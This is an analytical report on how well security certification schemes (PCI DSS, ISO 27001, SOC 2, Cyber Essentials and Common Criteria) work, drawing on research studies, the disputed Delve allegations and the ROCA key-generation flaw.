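American hospitals attested to their security because the government paid them to, but other businesses often have to convince a bank or a customer that they are secure. A shop that takes cards has to show its bank that it complies with PCI DSS, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. A firm that handles data for other companies may not win their business without an ISO 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report.

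### What each scheme checks

| | PCI DSS | ISO 27001 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Protection of card data | How a firm manages information security | A service provider's controls over customers' data |
| Yardstick | A fixed list of controls | Requirements for a management system | One to five sets of criteria, chosen for each report |
| Who checks | The firm itself, a scanning company and, for large merchants, an on-site assessor | A certification body | A licensed accountant |
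| How often | Scans every three months | A three-year certificate with yearly checks | Normally every year |

The firm under assessment pays in all three schemes.

PCI DSS is the closest of the three to a checklist. The major card companies set up the council that writes it, and its 12 requirements break down into hundreds of controls. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) explains that every merchant fills in a questionnaire about its own security and has an outside company scan its systems over the internet. Only merchants with more than a million card transactions a year may also need an on-site audit, so most online shops rely on a self-declaration and an automated scan.

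ISO 27001 is an international standard from 2005. It requires a firm to assess its risks, choose measures to deal with them, and keep checking and improving those measures, so two certified firms can have quite different measures in place. Podrecca's doctoral thesis, *ISO/IEC 27001* (2023), counts about 85,000 certificates worldwide in 2020. Netflix, for example, asks its post-production partners for a certificate.

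A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on whether a provider's controls are suitable and work. It can cover one or more of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Amy Pawlicki of the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, therefore says in the Journal of Accountancy article *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that SOC 2 is not a certification. Accountants call it an attestation, but unlike the hospitals' attestations, it involves an outside check.

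These duties come mainly from contracts. US federal law doesn't require PCI DSS, but Rahaman and colleagues note that laws in Nevada, Minnesota and Washington refer to it. Nevada's law requires merchants that accept cards to comply. Elsewhere, the main penalty merchants face for not complying is a fine passed on through their bank. Park and Hastings (2025) report in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* that industry sources put this fine at $5,000 to $100,000 a month. They point out that the bank has little reason to be strict, because the merchant is its customer.

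### How many firms comply with PCI DSS

The share of organisations in full compliance fell from 43.4% in 2020 to 32.4% in 2022 and 14.3% in 2023, according to figures from the telecoms company Verizon that Park and Hastings cite. They treat the 2023 figure as a temporary dip while firms prepared for a new version of the standard.

Full compliance is a very demanding measure. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, counted 851 controls in the 2016 version. A firm with a 99.9% chance of having each control in place would have only about a 43% chance of having all of them, if lapses were independent.

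Park and Hastings blame weak enforcement for the low rate of PCI DSS compliance, because they find much higher rates under laws with stronger sanctions, including 92% for HIPAA and 87% for the GDPR. But they calculated those two rates from the number of penalties, not from whether organisations complied. They divided the number of penalties in a year by the number of organisations covered, multiplied the result by 10,000 and subtracted it from 1. A law under which nobody was penalised would therefore score 100%. The score also depends on the multiplier, and using 100,000 would have given the GDPR minus 34%. HHS's own audits found far lower compliance with HIPAA's risk analysis requirement. The comparison therefore doesn't show that weak enforcement explains the low rate for PCI DSS, though it may well be part of the problem.

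There is little evidence that the standard reduces card fraud. Park and Hastings cite two earlier studies for the claim but don't test it themselves. Rahaman and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals obtained the details of 60 million US cards in 2018, but that doesn't show how many they would have obtained without the standard. Card companies could use their own records to compare fraud at merchants just above and just below the size at which on-site audits become compulsory. This would at least show whether the audits reduce fraud more than the questionnaire and the scan do alone.

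### A shop with 35 deliberate flaws

Rahaman and colleagues tested the scans by building an online shop, planting 35 security flaws in it and paying commercial scanning services to certify it. A scanner could in principle detect 29 of the flaws from outside. The other six concerned stored data, such as unencrypted card numbers, which scanners can't reach from outside. The card industry's rules required merchants to fix 26 of the 29 detectable flaws before getting a certificate.

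The team had each service scan the shop with every flaw in place. They then fixed only what the service required, ordered another scan, and recorded which flaws remained when the shop passed. The council that runs PCI DSS had approved four of the six services. The other two sold PCI scans without its approval.

| Service | Approved | Price per year | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
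|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | $2,995 | 17 | 18 |
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 | 21 | 7 |
| 3 | No | $804 | 7 | 25 |
| 4 | Yes | $495 | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | No | $236 | 16 | 20 |

All six services certified a shop that should have failed. Even the best one left seven flaws that the rules required merchants to fix. Customers' passwords still travelled unencrypted, and an attacker could send commands to the shop's database through the login form. Services 1 and 4 used the same scanning system, so the test covered only five systems. Service 1 charged six times as much as service 4 for the same scan.

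Some of the missed flaws are hard to find from outside. Rahaman and colleagues also tested four general website scanners on flaws the PCI services had missed, and the scanners did little better. Only one of the four found either of the two database flaws.

Services that found a flaw and certified the shop anyway don't have this excuse. All six noticed that the database was open to the internet. The council's guidelines recommend failing any site with this problem, but only services 2 and 5 required a fix. Rahaman and colleagues suggest that a strict scanning company may lose customers to a lenient one. Experiments in other industries support this explanation. Auditors reported more honestly when the firm they inspected did not choose or pay them.

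Buyers can't easily reward the better services either. Some vendors' terms forbid customers to publish test results, so Rahaman and colleagues left out all the vendors' names. They sent their findings to the council, which said it updates its own tests of scanners and warns or removes vendors after customers complain.

The questionnaire does little to make up for weak scans. The longest version for merchants has 340 questions, and a scanner could check the answers to only 31. A small merchant's bank has to trust the merchant's answers to the rest. A merchant that lies to its bank may be liable under ordinary contract or fraud law, so Rahaman and colleagues seem to have gone too far in thinking that a false answer would have no direct legal consequences.

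To see whether real shops had similar flaws, the team ran 17 harmless checks on 1,203 websites that took card payments. Of these sites, 1,031 (86%) had at least one flaw that merchants must fix. The most common flaw, on 63% of sites, was loading a script from elsewhere without checking that nobody had altered it. More alarming flaws were rarer. Sensitive information could travel unencrypted on 14% of sites, and 5% had a database port open to the internet.

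The 86% doesn't prove that certified shops are insecure at that rate. Because banks require a scan, Rahaman and colleagues assumed that the sites had passed one and did not check. Some of the flaws may also have been on servers that the standard did not cover because they never handled card data. The experiment with the planted flaws is better evidence, because the team knew what was wrong with the shop when each service certified it.

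### Was Target compliant when it was breached?

Larger merchants get an on-site audit, which can check much more than a scan can. Auditors certified the American retailer Target as compliant with PCI DSS in September 2013, according to Stevens and colleagues. In November, intruders who had obtained a contractor's login moved through Target's network to its tills and began stealing the details of 40 million payment cards.

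Target said it had been certified as compliant with PCI DSS. But Visa had already said, after earlier breaches, that investigators had never found a breached company to be compliant at the time of its breach. Target later settled with the banks that sued it, so no court decided whether it still met the standard when it was breached in November.

Both sides could be right, because an audit describes a firm on the days the auditors visit. Stevens and colleagues report that many organisations do compliance work just before an audit and neglect it afterwards. One PCI assessor told them that firms typically assign one or two employees to fix known problems in the 30 to 40 days before an inspection.

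But the industry's answer also makes the standard almost impossible to fault. If investigators check 851 controls after a breach, they will probably find a lapse. On the assumptions used earlier, they would find one at 57% of firms, whether or not anyone had broken in. A lapse therefore doesn't show that compliance would have kept the firm safe. To test whether lapses make breaches more likely, investigators would have to inspect similar firms that had no breach just as thoroughly and compare how often each control was missing.

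### What perfect compliance leaves open

Stevens and colleagues avoided this argument by assuming that a firm follows the standard to the letter and asking what could still go wrong. Six security researchers read three American standards line by line: PCI DSS, the tax authority's rules for protecting tax data, and one of the security standards for the electric grid. They kept an issue only if every researcher who had worked on that standard agreed, and rated each issue by how likely it was and how much damage it could do.

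They found 148 issues in the three standards, 46 of them in PCI DSS. They rated eight of the 46 as high-risk, 22 as moderate and 16 as low. An experienced assessor from a member organisation of the PCI council reviewed 20 of the PCI DSS issues, including all eight high-risk ones. He confirmed from his own experience that 18 had caused security problems and called the other two plausible.

Most of the issues in PCI DSS were gaps in its instructions. The standard required firms to fix weaknesses found in a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, but set no deadline and did not specify who was responsible. It also relied on antivirus software, which misses many malicious programs.

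Another gap was that the standard's protections covered only the part of the network that held card data, so a firm could pass with no security controls anywhere else. An intruder could get into a neglected system and try to move from there to the card data, much as in the Target breach. Stevens and colleagues report that version 4 of the standard was to extend its guidance to the whole network.

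Some rules can make security worse. In PCI DSS, assessors made certain extra checks only if a firm used automated monitoring or a particular kind of wireless scanning. A firm that used neither couldn't fail those checks, which gave firms a reason to avoid using either. The researchers rated this as a low risk. The tax authority's rules required staff to change their passwords regularly, which encourages people to write the new ones down. An expert who had helped write the electric grid's standards said the regulator fined companies even for violations they reported themselves, so a company that looked for extra problems could be punished for finding them.

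All four experts whom Stevens and colleagues consulted had seen auditors use security standards as line-by-line checklists. This weakens the objection to the method that nobody is supposed to follow a standard word for word and do nothing else. A stronger objection is that a list of possible weaknesses doesn't show how often attackers exploit them. Only one expert reviewed the PCI findings, and good firms may already have closed the gaps. New York City's cyber defence office, for example, had added its own safeguards against several of the weaknesses in the tax rules.

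A follow-up paper, *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022), studied organisations that add their own measures in this way. These measures worsen the selection problem in any comparison between certified and uncertified firms.

### ISO 27001: a rise in share price is not a fall in breaches

Studies of the effects of ISO 27001 certification tend to measure the firm's finances. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* (Deane, Goldberg et al., 2019) examined 111 public announcements of certification using an event study, which compares a company's share price around an announcement with the price that general market movements would predict. Share prices rose more than predicted, by a statistically significant amount.

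In a longer event study of 143 US-listed companies, Podrecca concluded that certification paid off financially. This had not been obvious, because some firms had found that certification made them less flexible. Firms also often seek the certificate because customers ask for it.

When a firm announces that it has been certified, its share price may rise because investors expect fewer breaches or because they expect more sales to customers that insist on the certificate. The price could therefore rise even if certification had no effect on security. If investors already expected the announcement, the price would stay the same even if certification prevented many breaches.

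Neither study counted breaches, so neither can show whether certified firms lose less data. Podrecca notes that researchers have repeatedly questioned whether security standards work.

A study of breaches would be difficult but possible. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel could examine what happened after workplace safety certification because they had injury records from certified and uncertified workplaces. Researchers could similarly match the dates of ISO 27001 certificates with the breaches that firms have to report. They would need to know which part of each firm the certificate covered, since a company can certify one division and lose data from another. They would also face the same reporting problem as the hospital studies. Insurance claims partly avoid that problem, and Britain has claims data for Cyber Essentials, a certificate with a much shorter list of controls. Firms that hold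 it make fewer claims.

### SOC 2 and the allegations against Delve

A customer that receives a SOC 2 report usually can't inspect the supplier's systems, so it has to trust that the accountant did the work. Dozens of software companies now sell tools for preparing these reports, and some promise results within weeks or even hours, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (February 2026). The tools can save time by collecting evidence directly from a client's systems. But some of these companies also refer clients to accounting firms in their own networks, and accountants quoted in the article worry that these firms sign large numbers of nearly identical reports. One accountant said any five would be the same except for the client's logo.

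These accountants compete with the firms they criticise, and the AICPA represents a profession whose fees are under pressure. Neither the article nor Pawlicki's interview gives a figure for how many reports are poor. Pawlicki believes most providers hire credible firms.

In March 2026 an anonymous writer made much more serious accusations against one vendor, Delve. Two students had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 to found the company, which investors had valued at $300 million (The Tech, *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*, 2026). The writer, who claims to be a former client, alleges that Delve produced fake evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and told clients they were fully compliant when major requirements had been skipped (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026).

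Delve's founders deny this, and in a video on 3 April they called the posts a smear campaign based on fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. No charge or court ruling against the company is publicly known, so the allegations remain unproven.

The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways". Delve said it was dropping substandard audit firms from its network and offering clients free repeat audits and penetration tests, according to the Mexican university UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. One founder admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Delve's response suggests that some clients had received poor audits, but it doesn't establish that anyone faked them.

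If the allegations are true, some of Delve's clients may have been misled, along with the customers who relied on their reports. The Tech notes that these clients include companies that process health data covered by HIPAA. Those companies could have believed they were complying with HIPAA when they weren't.

The AICPA responded to the wider problem in May 2026 with new guidance for peer reviewers, the accountants who check other accounting firms' work. Checking one SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. When reviewers see warning signs such as unreasonably short timelines, they may compare about five of a firm's reports for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests.

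This comparison is an easy way to catch copied reports, but an original report can still be wrong, and the method depends on firms taking part in peer review. Outside researchers would struggle to repeat it because SOC 2 reports go only to a restricted group of readers. They could instead adapt the flawed-shop experiment by setting up a small company with known weaknesses and commissioning reports from several accounting firms. This would show how often accountants find the weaknesses, which neither the AICPA's guidance nor the argument over Delve can settle.

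## Cyber Essentials: a short list of basic controls with fewer insurance claims

Britain's Cyber Essentials certificate covers five basic controls, compared with hundreds in PCI DSS. An insurer has compared claims from organisations with and without the certificate, and the British government says certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim. If certification caused that difference, its effect would be far larger than any that researchers have found for hospital attestations.

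### Five controls and two levels of checking

The government launched Cyber Essentials in June 2014. Its security specialists had investigated attacks on several large organisations and found that capable attackers were using ordinary techniques. One or more of five controls would have stopped the attacks from progressing, according to Anne W, in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a blog post from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The five are:

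- firewalls, which block unnecessary connections from the internet;
- secure configuration, such as changing default passwords and removing unused software;
- user access control, which limits each person to the systems they need;
- malware protection, such as antivirus software;
- security update management, which means installing fixes for known flaws.

Industry experts suggested many more controls. NCSC's brochure *Cyber Essentials* (2025) explains that officials asked whether each addition would make a real difference against internet attacks that use publicly known tools. They also knew that a longer list would be harder and more expensive for firms to follow, so they kept it to five.

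At the basic level, an organisation answers an online questionnaire, a board member signs it, and a licensed company reviews the answers. A third party issues the certificate, but the evidence is mostly what the organisation reports about itself. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent tests on a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year. Only 1.1% of applicants fail the basic level, which could mean that they fix problems before applying or that the reviewers are lenient.

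The case for the scheme is good. Its controls address weaknesses that attackers use, and small firms can afford them. The evidence on claims comes from an insurer, which loses money if it misjudges risk. The insurer also covers smaller certified organisations as part of the certification package, which would be unprofitable if they claimed often.

### Would the controls stop known attacks?

*Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) tested the controls on paper. The team drew 200 security flaws at random from the 10,488 that a public database had listed over two years. They then interviewed four small firms, in finance, scientific services, web development and hotels, and reviewed their networks to see which flaws applied to each. Two researchers independently judged whether the five controls would protect the firms.

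Of the 200 flaws, 137 applied to at least one firm.

| Protection from the five controls | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 95 | 69.3% |
| Partial | 40 | 29.2% |
| None | 2 | 1.5% |

The share of flaws with full protection ranged from 62% to 72% across the four firms, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual network. In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the firm would stay exposed until the manufacturer released a fix. Official documents often cite a figure of 99%, which counts partial protection as success. It comes from an earlier report on the same project, *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015).

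The study involved no attacks on the firms' networks, and the researchers assumed that each firm applied the controls almost perfectly, including installing every update promptly. They also left out phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into opening a file or giving away a password. They counted each flaw equally, whether or not criminals were using it.

The 2015 report found that none of the flaws would be mitigated without the controls, but having none of them is an unrealistic starting point. Three of the four firms already had automatic updates switched on for at least some machines, and the hotel also had antivirus software. Certification would therefore have improved their security by less than the table suggests.

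Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) studied real attacks in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*. A security company gave them reports on 50 breaches, 45 of which had enough detail to use. For each of the 45, they diagrammed the steps that led to the damage and marked where a control could have interrupted them.

The five controls alone would have blocked the earliest step in 25 of the 45 breaches. They would have closed every route through the whole first phase of the attack in only 17. Doing so in the other 28 would also have required measures that Cyber Essentials doesn't include, such as staff training or monitoring. Training would have helped in 23 breaches and monitoring in 26. Backups would have helped the victims of all nine ransomware attacks recover.

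These results depend on the researchers' judgement in hindsight. The sample also leaves out attacks that basic controls stopped, because those never became breaches, so it probably understates the controls' effect. Installing updates mattered less here than in the paper test, where it was the most useful control. That makes sense, because the paper test began with a list of software flaws and many of the real attacks began with phishing.

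Together, the two studies make it plausible that the controls prevent a large share of simple attacks, but they don't show whether certified firms keep the controls working. *Mind the security gap* (2023), a thesis on the scheme's suitability for large organisations, concluded that neither level of the scheme gives independent assurance. It relied on a survey of large organisations, a review of every question and test, and an interview with one former assessor. It also notes that some certified organisations have suffered high-profile breaches, but we would expect some even if certification greatly reduced the risk.

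### Where the 92% comes from

In October 2024 the cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, said the government could "now prove" that the scheme improves security, and gave the 92% figure as evidence (Clark, in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*). Anne W traces the figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. Neither of them gives the number of claims, the period they cover or any adjustment for the organisations' size and sector, and nor does the NCSC's brochure.

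In 2023 the NCSC reported that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate, based on claims from 2022, according to Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). The 92% figure probably comes from the same comparison with newer data, though the official statements don't confirm this.

The year before, NCSC (2022) had put the reduction at 60% for small and medium-sized firms. If the three figures are comparable, certified firms went from making 40% as many claims as uncertified firms to 8% as many. The five controls stayed the same throughout, so it is hard to believe they became five times as effective in about two years. A small number of claims or a change in the comparison group seems a more likely explanation.

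The comparison has other weaknesses. The free policy goes only to organisations with a turnover under £20 million that have certified their whole organisation, so the figure is weak evidence about large companies. IASME, the company that runs the scheme, says on its page *Cyber Liability Insurance* that the policy covers losses up to £25,000 and excludes money stolen electronically, so a firm that pays a fraudster's fake invoice can't claim for the money.

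Uncertified policyholders are also an unusual group. Only 10% of British businesses have a dedicated cyber insurance policy, according to a government survey cited in HW Chamber's *Sutcliffe becomes a new BIBA Accredited Cyber Insurance Broker (ACIB)*. Firms may buy a policy because they are careful or because they have already had security problems. A firm that paid for its policy may also be more likely to remember it and claim than a firm that received one with its certificate.

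Ministers have since repeated the figure without answering these questions. In May 2025 a minister in the House of Lords was still using the 80% figure, according to Westminster Brief's *Improving cyber resilience*. In January 2026 another minister described the scheme as "shown to reduce the likelihood of a cyber insurance claim by 92%" (Parallel Parliament (2026)), which presents a difference between two groups as an effect of the scheme.

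The government can't check the figure against its own records. When asked in December 2025 how many certified organisations had later reported a cyber incident, the minister said the department didn't hold that data (Parallel Parliament (2025)). In an earlier answer, the government said it had no figures on payouts either, because the insurance is a commercial arrangement (Parallel Parliament).

### How much of the gap could selection explain?

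As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 uncertified policyholders make 100 claims in a year and 1,000 certified ones make 8. Suppose also that firms are either careful or careless, and that without a certificate, careful firms make 4 claims a year per 100 firms and careless firms make 16.

| Invented figures | Careful firms | Careless firms | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertified | 500 | 500 | 20 + 80 = 100 |
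| Certified, if the certificate had no effect | 900 | 100 | 36 + 16 = 52 |
| Certified, as observed | 900 | 100 | 8 |

The certified group made 92 fewer claims than the uncertified group. Selection accounts for 48 of these, because the certified group would have made only 52 claims without the certificate. The certificate accounts for the other 44, so its true effect is an 85% reduction, from 52 claims to 8. Even if every certified firm were careful, the group would have made 40 claims without the certificate, and the reduction would still be 80%.

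The size of the gap is the best argument for taking the official figure seriously. If selection alone explained the 92% gap, certified firms would already have been 12.5 times less likely to claim than other firms before they were certified.

Apart from selection, certified firms may also claim for a smaller share of their incidents. If they claimed for only half of the incidents that an uncertified firm would claim for, their 8 claims would represent 16 incidents, a 69% reduction from 52. If they were also all careful and claimed for only a quarter, their 8 claims would represent 32 incidents, a 20% reduction from 40. Cyber Essentials probably reduces claims, but we can't tell from the published data whether the effect is closer to 20% or 90%.

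### Who gets certified

Fewer than 1% of eligible organisations, about 31,000 of more than 5 million, had a certificate at the scheme's tenth anniversary, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. The 5 million include millions of very small businesses. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) compares the certificates issued between July 2025 and June 2026 with the number of businesses that have employees. By that measure, take-up was about 52% among large employers, 24% among medium-sized firms, 7.4% among small firms and 1.4% among those with fewer than ten staff.

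The free insurance is for smaller organisations, where take-up is lowest, so the certified firms in the claims data are probably far from typical. But in Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 35% said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it, so not all of them volunteered out of a special interest in security. This reduces the concern that more cautious firms choose to get certified, but it may introduce another selection effect, since a small firm that can win a government contract probably has better-run computers than one that can't.

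Low take-up also limits how many incidents the scheme can prevent nationally. If certified and uncertified organisations started with the same risk, certifying fewer than 1% of them would prevent fewer than 1% of incidents, even if the certificate worked perfectly.

### What the official evaluation measured

Clark also cited an evaluation that the government had commissioned from Pye Tait Consulting. Pye Tait surveyed 606 organisations that had the certificate or had let it lapse, and 516 that had never had one, and added 33 interviews and three case studies. It considered surveying organisations before and after certification, but chose to compare the two groups because this was quicker.

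The study did not count successful attacks, because attacks can be rare and organisations may not want to disclose them. Most of its results are therefore opinions. Among users of the scheme, 82% were confident that the controls protect against common threats, and 91% said certification had made them more confident in their own protection.

These answers are hard to interpret because organisations that had never been certified were about as confident in their security and their understanding of it. Pye Tait Consulting reasonably suspects that the uncertified organisations were overconfident, but if so, the confidence of certified organisations isn't good evidence either. Certified organisations also thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place without the scheme, and if they were right, certification changed little.

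The two groups also joined the survey in different ways. The scheme's operator and the companies that issue certificates sent the survey link to their own customers, who may have been unusually satisfied. Researchers telephoned most of the others, and only 6% of those they contacted took part.

Of 53 organisations with an ISO 27001 certificate but no Cyber Essentials certificate, 42% said they met only some of the five controls. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but they suggest that a firm can have an elaborate system for managing security and still lack some basic controls.

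The evaluation contains very little about incidents. Only 8% of users had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage supplier risks, and 57% said it was too difficult to tell.

### A better test

Stronger evidence comes from St James's Place, a financial services company that required more than 2,800 partner firms to get Cyber Essentials Plus. It says that security incidents then fell by around 80%. Because the whole network had to take part, the drop can't be explained by more careful firms choosing to certify. A general decline in attacks is also an unlikely explanation, since The Record described attacks in Britain as at record highs in 2024. But the NCSC brochure reporting the case gives no dates or incident counts, and the company may have made other security changes at the same time. Introducing the requirement in stages would have let the company compare firms that had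 already certified with those still waiting.

A randomised trial could test whether certification itself reduces claims. The government has already paid for 554 small organisations in higher-risk sectors to get Cyber Essentials Plus. It could allocate the next round of places by lottery and give the same insurance to every firm that enters. If 5% of uncertified firms claim each year, about 200 firms in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 92% reduction in claims, and about 900 in each group would give the same chance of detecting a 50% reduction.

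Researchers should also test the controls in both groups before and after, to see whether certified firms improved their security or only completed the questionnaire.

The insurer could provide evidence much sooner by publishing its claims by year, firm size and sector, with separate figures for the basic and Plus levels. It could also compare each firm's claims before and after certification. Government could match its list of certified organisations with the breaches that firms report to the data protection regulator, although certified firms may report more breaches because they are better at noticing them.

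The same data could help show whether five controls are still enough. In April 2026 the government was asked in a parliamentary question to align the scheme with insurers' standards, starting with backups, and the minister replied that it was talking to insurers and brokers (Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026)). Backups could make a ransomware attack much less costly, although they don't keep attackers out. A trial that recorded the size of losses as well as their number could show whether adding backups is worth the extra work for small firms.

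## Laboratory-certified security products that still had serious flaws

A Cyber Essentials certificate depends mostly on what a firm reports about itself. Makers of smart cards, firewalls and similar products can apply for a much more demanding certificate, which requires an independent laboratory to test the product. The main scheme is Common Criteria, an international standard that many governments rely on when they buy security products. It is the closest precedent for the checks that notified bodies will make on some AI systems under the EU AI Act.

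### From the maker's claims to a certificate

The maker first writes a security target, which identifies the product, lists the security claims the laboratory will check, and states which parts of the product fall outside the test. Many makers base it on a protection profile, a template for one type of product. The maker then hires a licensed laboratory, which tests the product and searches for weaknesses. A national body, such as France's ANSSI, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The process takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023).

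Many certificates state an evaluation assurance level (EAL) from 1 to 7. At a higher level, the maker supplies more evidence and the laboratory examines it more closely, but the product doesn't necessarily protect against more threats. *From ROCA (Fun & troubles with RSA keypairs) to improved security certification* (Matyáš, 2023) reports that countries in the scheme accept each other's certificates up to EAL2, and EU countries up to EAL4. The United States has dropped the levels and tests every product of a given type against the same profile.

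The maker decides which parts of a product are certified, so a certificate can leave out what matters most to a buyer. Janovsky and colleagues describe a network camera whose certification report assumed that attackers had "no chance" of connecting a device to its local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network interface. A buyer could discover this only by reading the certification documents. Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher on the same project, says these can run to about 100 pages in an interview by Zorz (2026), *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*.

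### When the maker fixes a flaw

A certificate applies to one version of a product in one configuration. When the maker releases a security update, customers can either install it and stop using the certified version, or keep the certified version with its known flaw. Certification schemes let makers extend a certificate to an updated version, but attackers move faster than that process, according to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former laboratory evaluator's review of failures in Common Criteria evaluations.

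Minor changes to a certified product don't need a full new evaluation. The maker analyses their impact, and the public gets a short maintenance report. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 of these reports on products with flaws disclosed after certification. One update, three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. Another apparently left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the instructions so that it would stay switched off. Several makers argued that a flaw lay outside the certified part of the product, but gave their reasons only in the confidential impact analysis.

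### ROCA: the primes that weren't random enough

In 2017 a team based mainly at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic announced a flaw, now known as ROCA, in software that the German company Infineon supplied for its security chips. Identity cards, laptops and login tokens used these chips to create keys for RSA, a widely used method of encrypting and signing data.

An RSA key starts with two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, which stay secret. The owner publishes their product, *N*. Multiplying the primes is easy, but working out *p* and *q* from *N* should be practically impossible if the primes are large and random. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith’s Attack*, found that every prime from Infineon's software had the form

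*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*).

*M* is a fixed number, and "mod *M*" means the remainder after dividing by *M*. Only *k* and the exponent *a* varied from one prime to the next. For a 512-bit key, *M* is the product of the first 39 primes (2 × 3 × 5 × … × 167). No number of this form is divisible by any of those 39 primes, so the chip spends less time testing candidates that turn out not to be prime. Nemec and colleagues think speed was the most likely reason for the formula.

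This made the primes less random. Each prime in a 512-bit key is 256 bits long, which allows up to 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. But *M* accounts for 219 of those bits, leaving 37 for *k*. The exponent adds 62 bits, so the software was choosing from only about 2⁹⁹ possibilities.

The pattern is easier to see with a smaller *M*, such as 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. Ordinary large primes can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210, but powers of 65537 leave only 12 of them. With the real *M* for a 512-bit key, the software's primes used about 2⁶² of the 2²¹⁶ possible remainders. That still left about 2⁹⁹ possible primes, too many to try one by one, but so much of each prime was predictable that the team could calculate the rest with known mathematics. They estimated that breaking a 2048-bit key, the length used on Estonian identity cards, would cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing time, and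 half that on average.

The affected devices included some with Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+ (level 5 with extra requirements) and others certified under FIPS 140-2, an American standard for cryptographic products. Nemec and colleagues checked the keys of 130,152 randomly selected Estonian citizens and found that 54.87% were vulnerable. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) gives totals of 800,000 affected cards in Estonia and at least a billion affected chips worldwide. In November 2017 Estonia blocked the certificates on 760,000 cards, which people used for services including health care and taxes, according to ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president*.

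Cardholders could fix their cards over the internet by switching to a different cryptographic method already on the card. The authority describes impersonation as a theoretical possibility, so the flaw greatly increased exposure but caused no known harm.

### Why the evaluation missed it

According to Matyáš, who was part of the team, certification covered the random numbers used to make a key and the way the chip used the finished key. It seems to have left out the step in which the software turned those numbers into primes. The random number generator was sound, so testing it would not have revealed the problem. Infineon also submitted the software for certification only as compiled code, without the source code.

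The rules may even have encouraged such shortcuts. FIPS 140-2 required primes with certain mathematical properties, and Nemec and colleagues list this requirement as one reason a manufacturer might build primes from smaller parts instead of choosing them at random.

Patel argues that an evaluation with limited time can't be expected to anticipate new discoveries. That is fair for the attack, but the warning sign was easier to find. Without access to the code, the researchers generated millions of keys on cards and in other software, compared them, and noticed that Infineon's primes left unevenly distributed remainders when divided by small numbers. A laboratory could have done the same, but it might not have recognised the danger, since the researchers themselves published the pattern in 2016 without realising how serious it was.

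Certificates also did little to help Estonia learn that its cards were affected. The researchers told Infineon in February 2017. In June an Austrian organisation warned EU countries, but the warning named two other products and a company other than Infineon. Janovsky and colleagues later found more than a hundred certificates linked to those two products. Estonia's was not among them, because its cards used a different certified chip with the same faulty software. The researchers formally contacted Estonia on 30 August. Matyáš reports that certification now examines key generation more closely.

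### Bank terminals with a narrow defence and a misleading label

With ROCA, the evaluation skipped a step inside the chip. *Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) examined a different problem in two widely used card terminals, the Ingenico i3300 and Verifone's Dione Xtreme. Their individual defences mostly worked, and both could detect some kinds of tampering, but the customer's PIN travelled unencrypted between the terminal and the card's chip over a connection with too little protection. Someone who recorded this traffic could get the PIN and enough data to make a magnetic-stripe copy of the card.

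ITPro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked* reports that researchers tapped the connection using only a bent paperclip, a needle and a short wire, although doing so should have cost $25,000.

APACS, the British payments industry's trade body, called the terminals "Common Criteria evaluated", which made them sound better tested than they were. A shopkeeper could easily take the phrase to mean certified, but GCHQ, the intelligence agency responsible for British certification, had not certified them. The case is therefore weaker evidence against Common Criteria certificates than it first appears, and better evidence that an industry can benefit from a scheme's reputation without going through all of its checks.

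### Certificates matched with known flaws

ROCA and the PIN terminals are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often certified products have serious flaws. The sec-certs project collected every certificate on the official Common Criteria website and used software to match the certified products to entries in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of security flaws. Two researchers checked a sample of 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% of the matches were correct.

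Of 5,356 certificates, 362 (6.8%) had at least one matching flaw. The true share is probably much higher, because the software could link only 684 certificates to any product in the database. About half of those had a known flaw, but that figure isn't representative, because products often enter the database when someone reports a flaw in them.

About 59% of the flaws became public after certification, so the laboratory could not have looked them up beforehand. The other 41% were already public. The data don't record whether the certified versions included fixes for these, so laboratories may not have overlooked them all.

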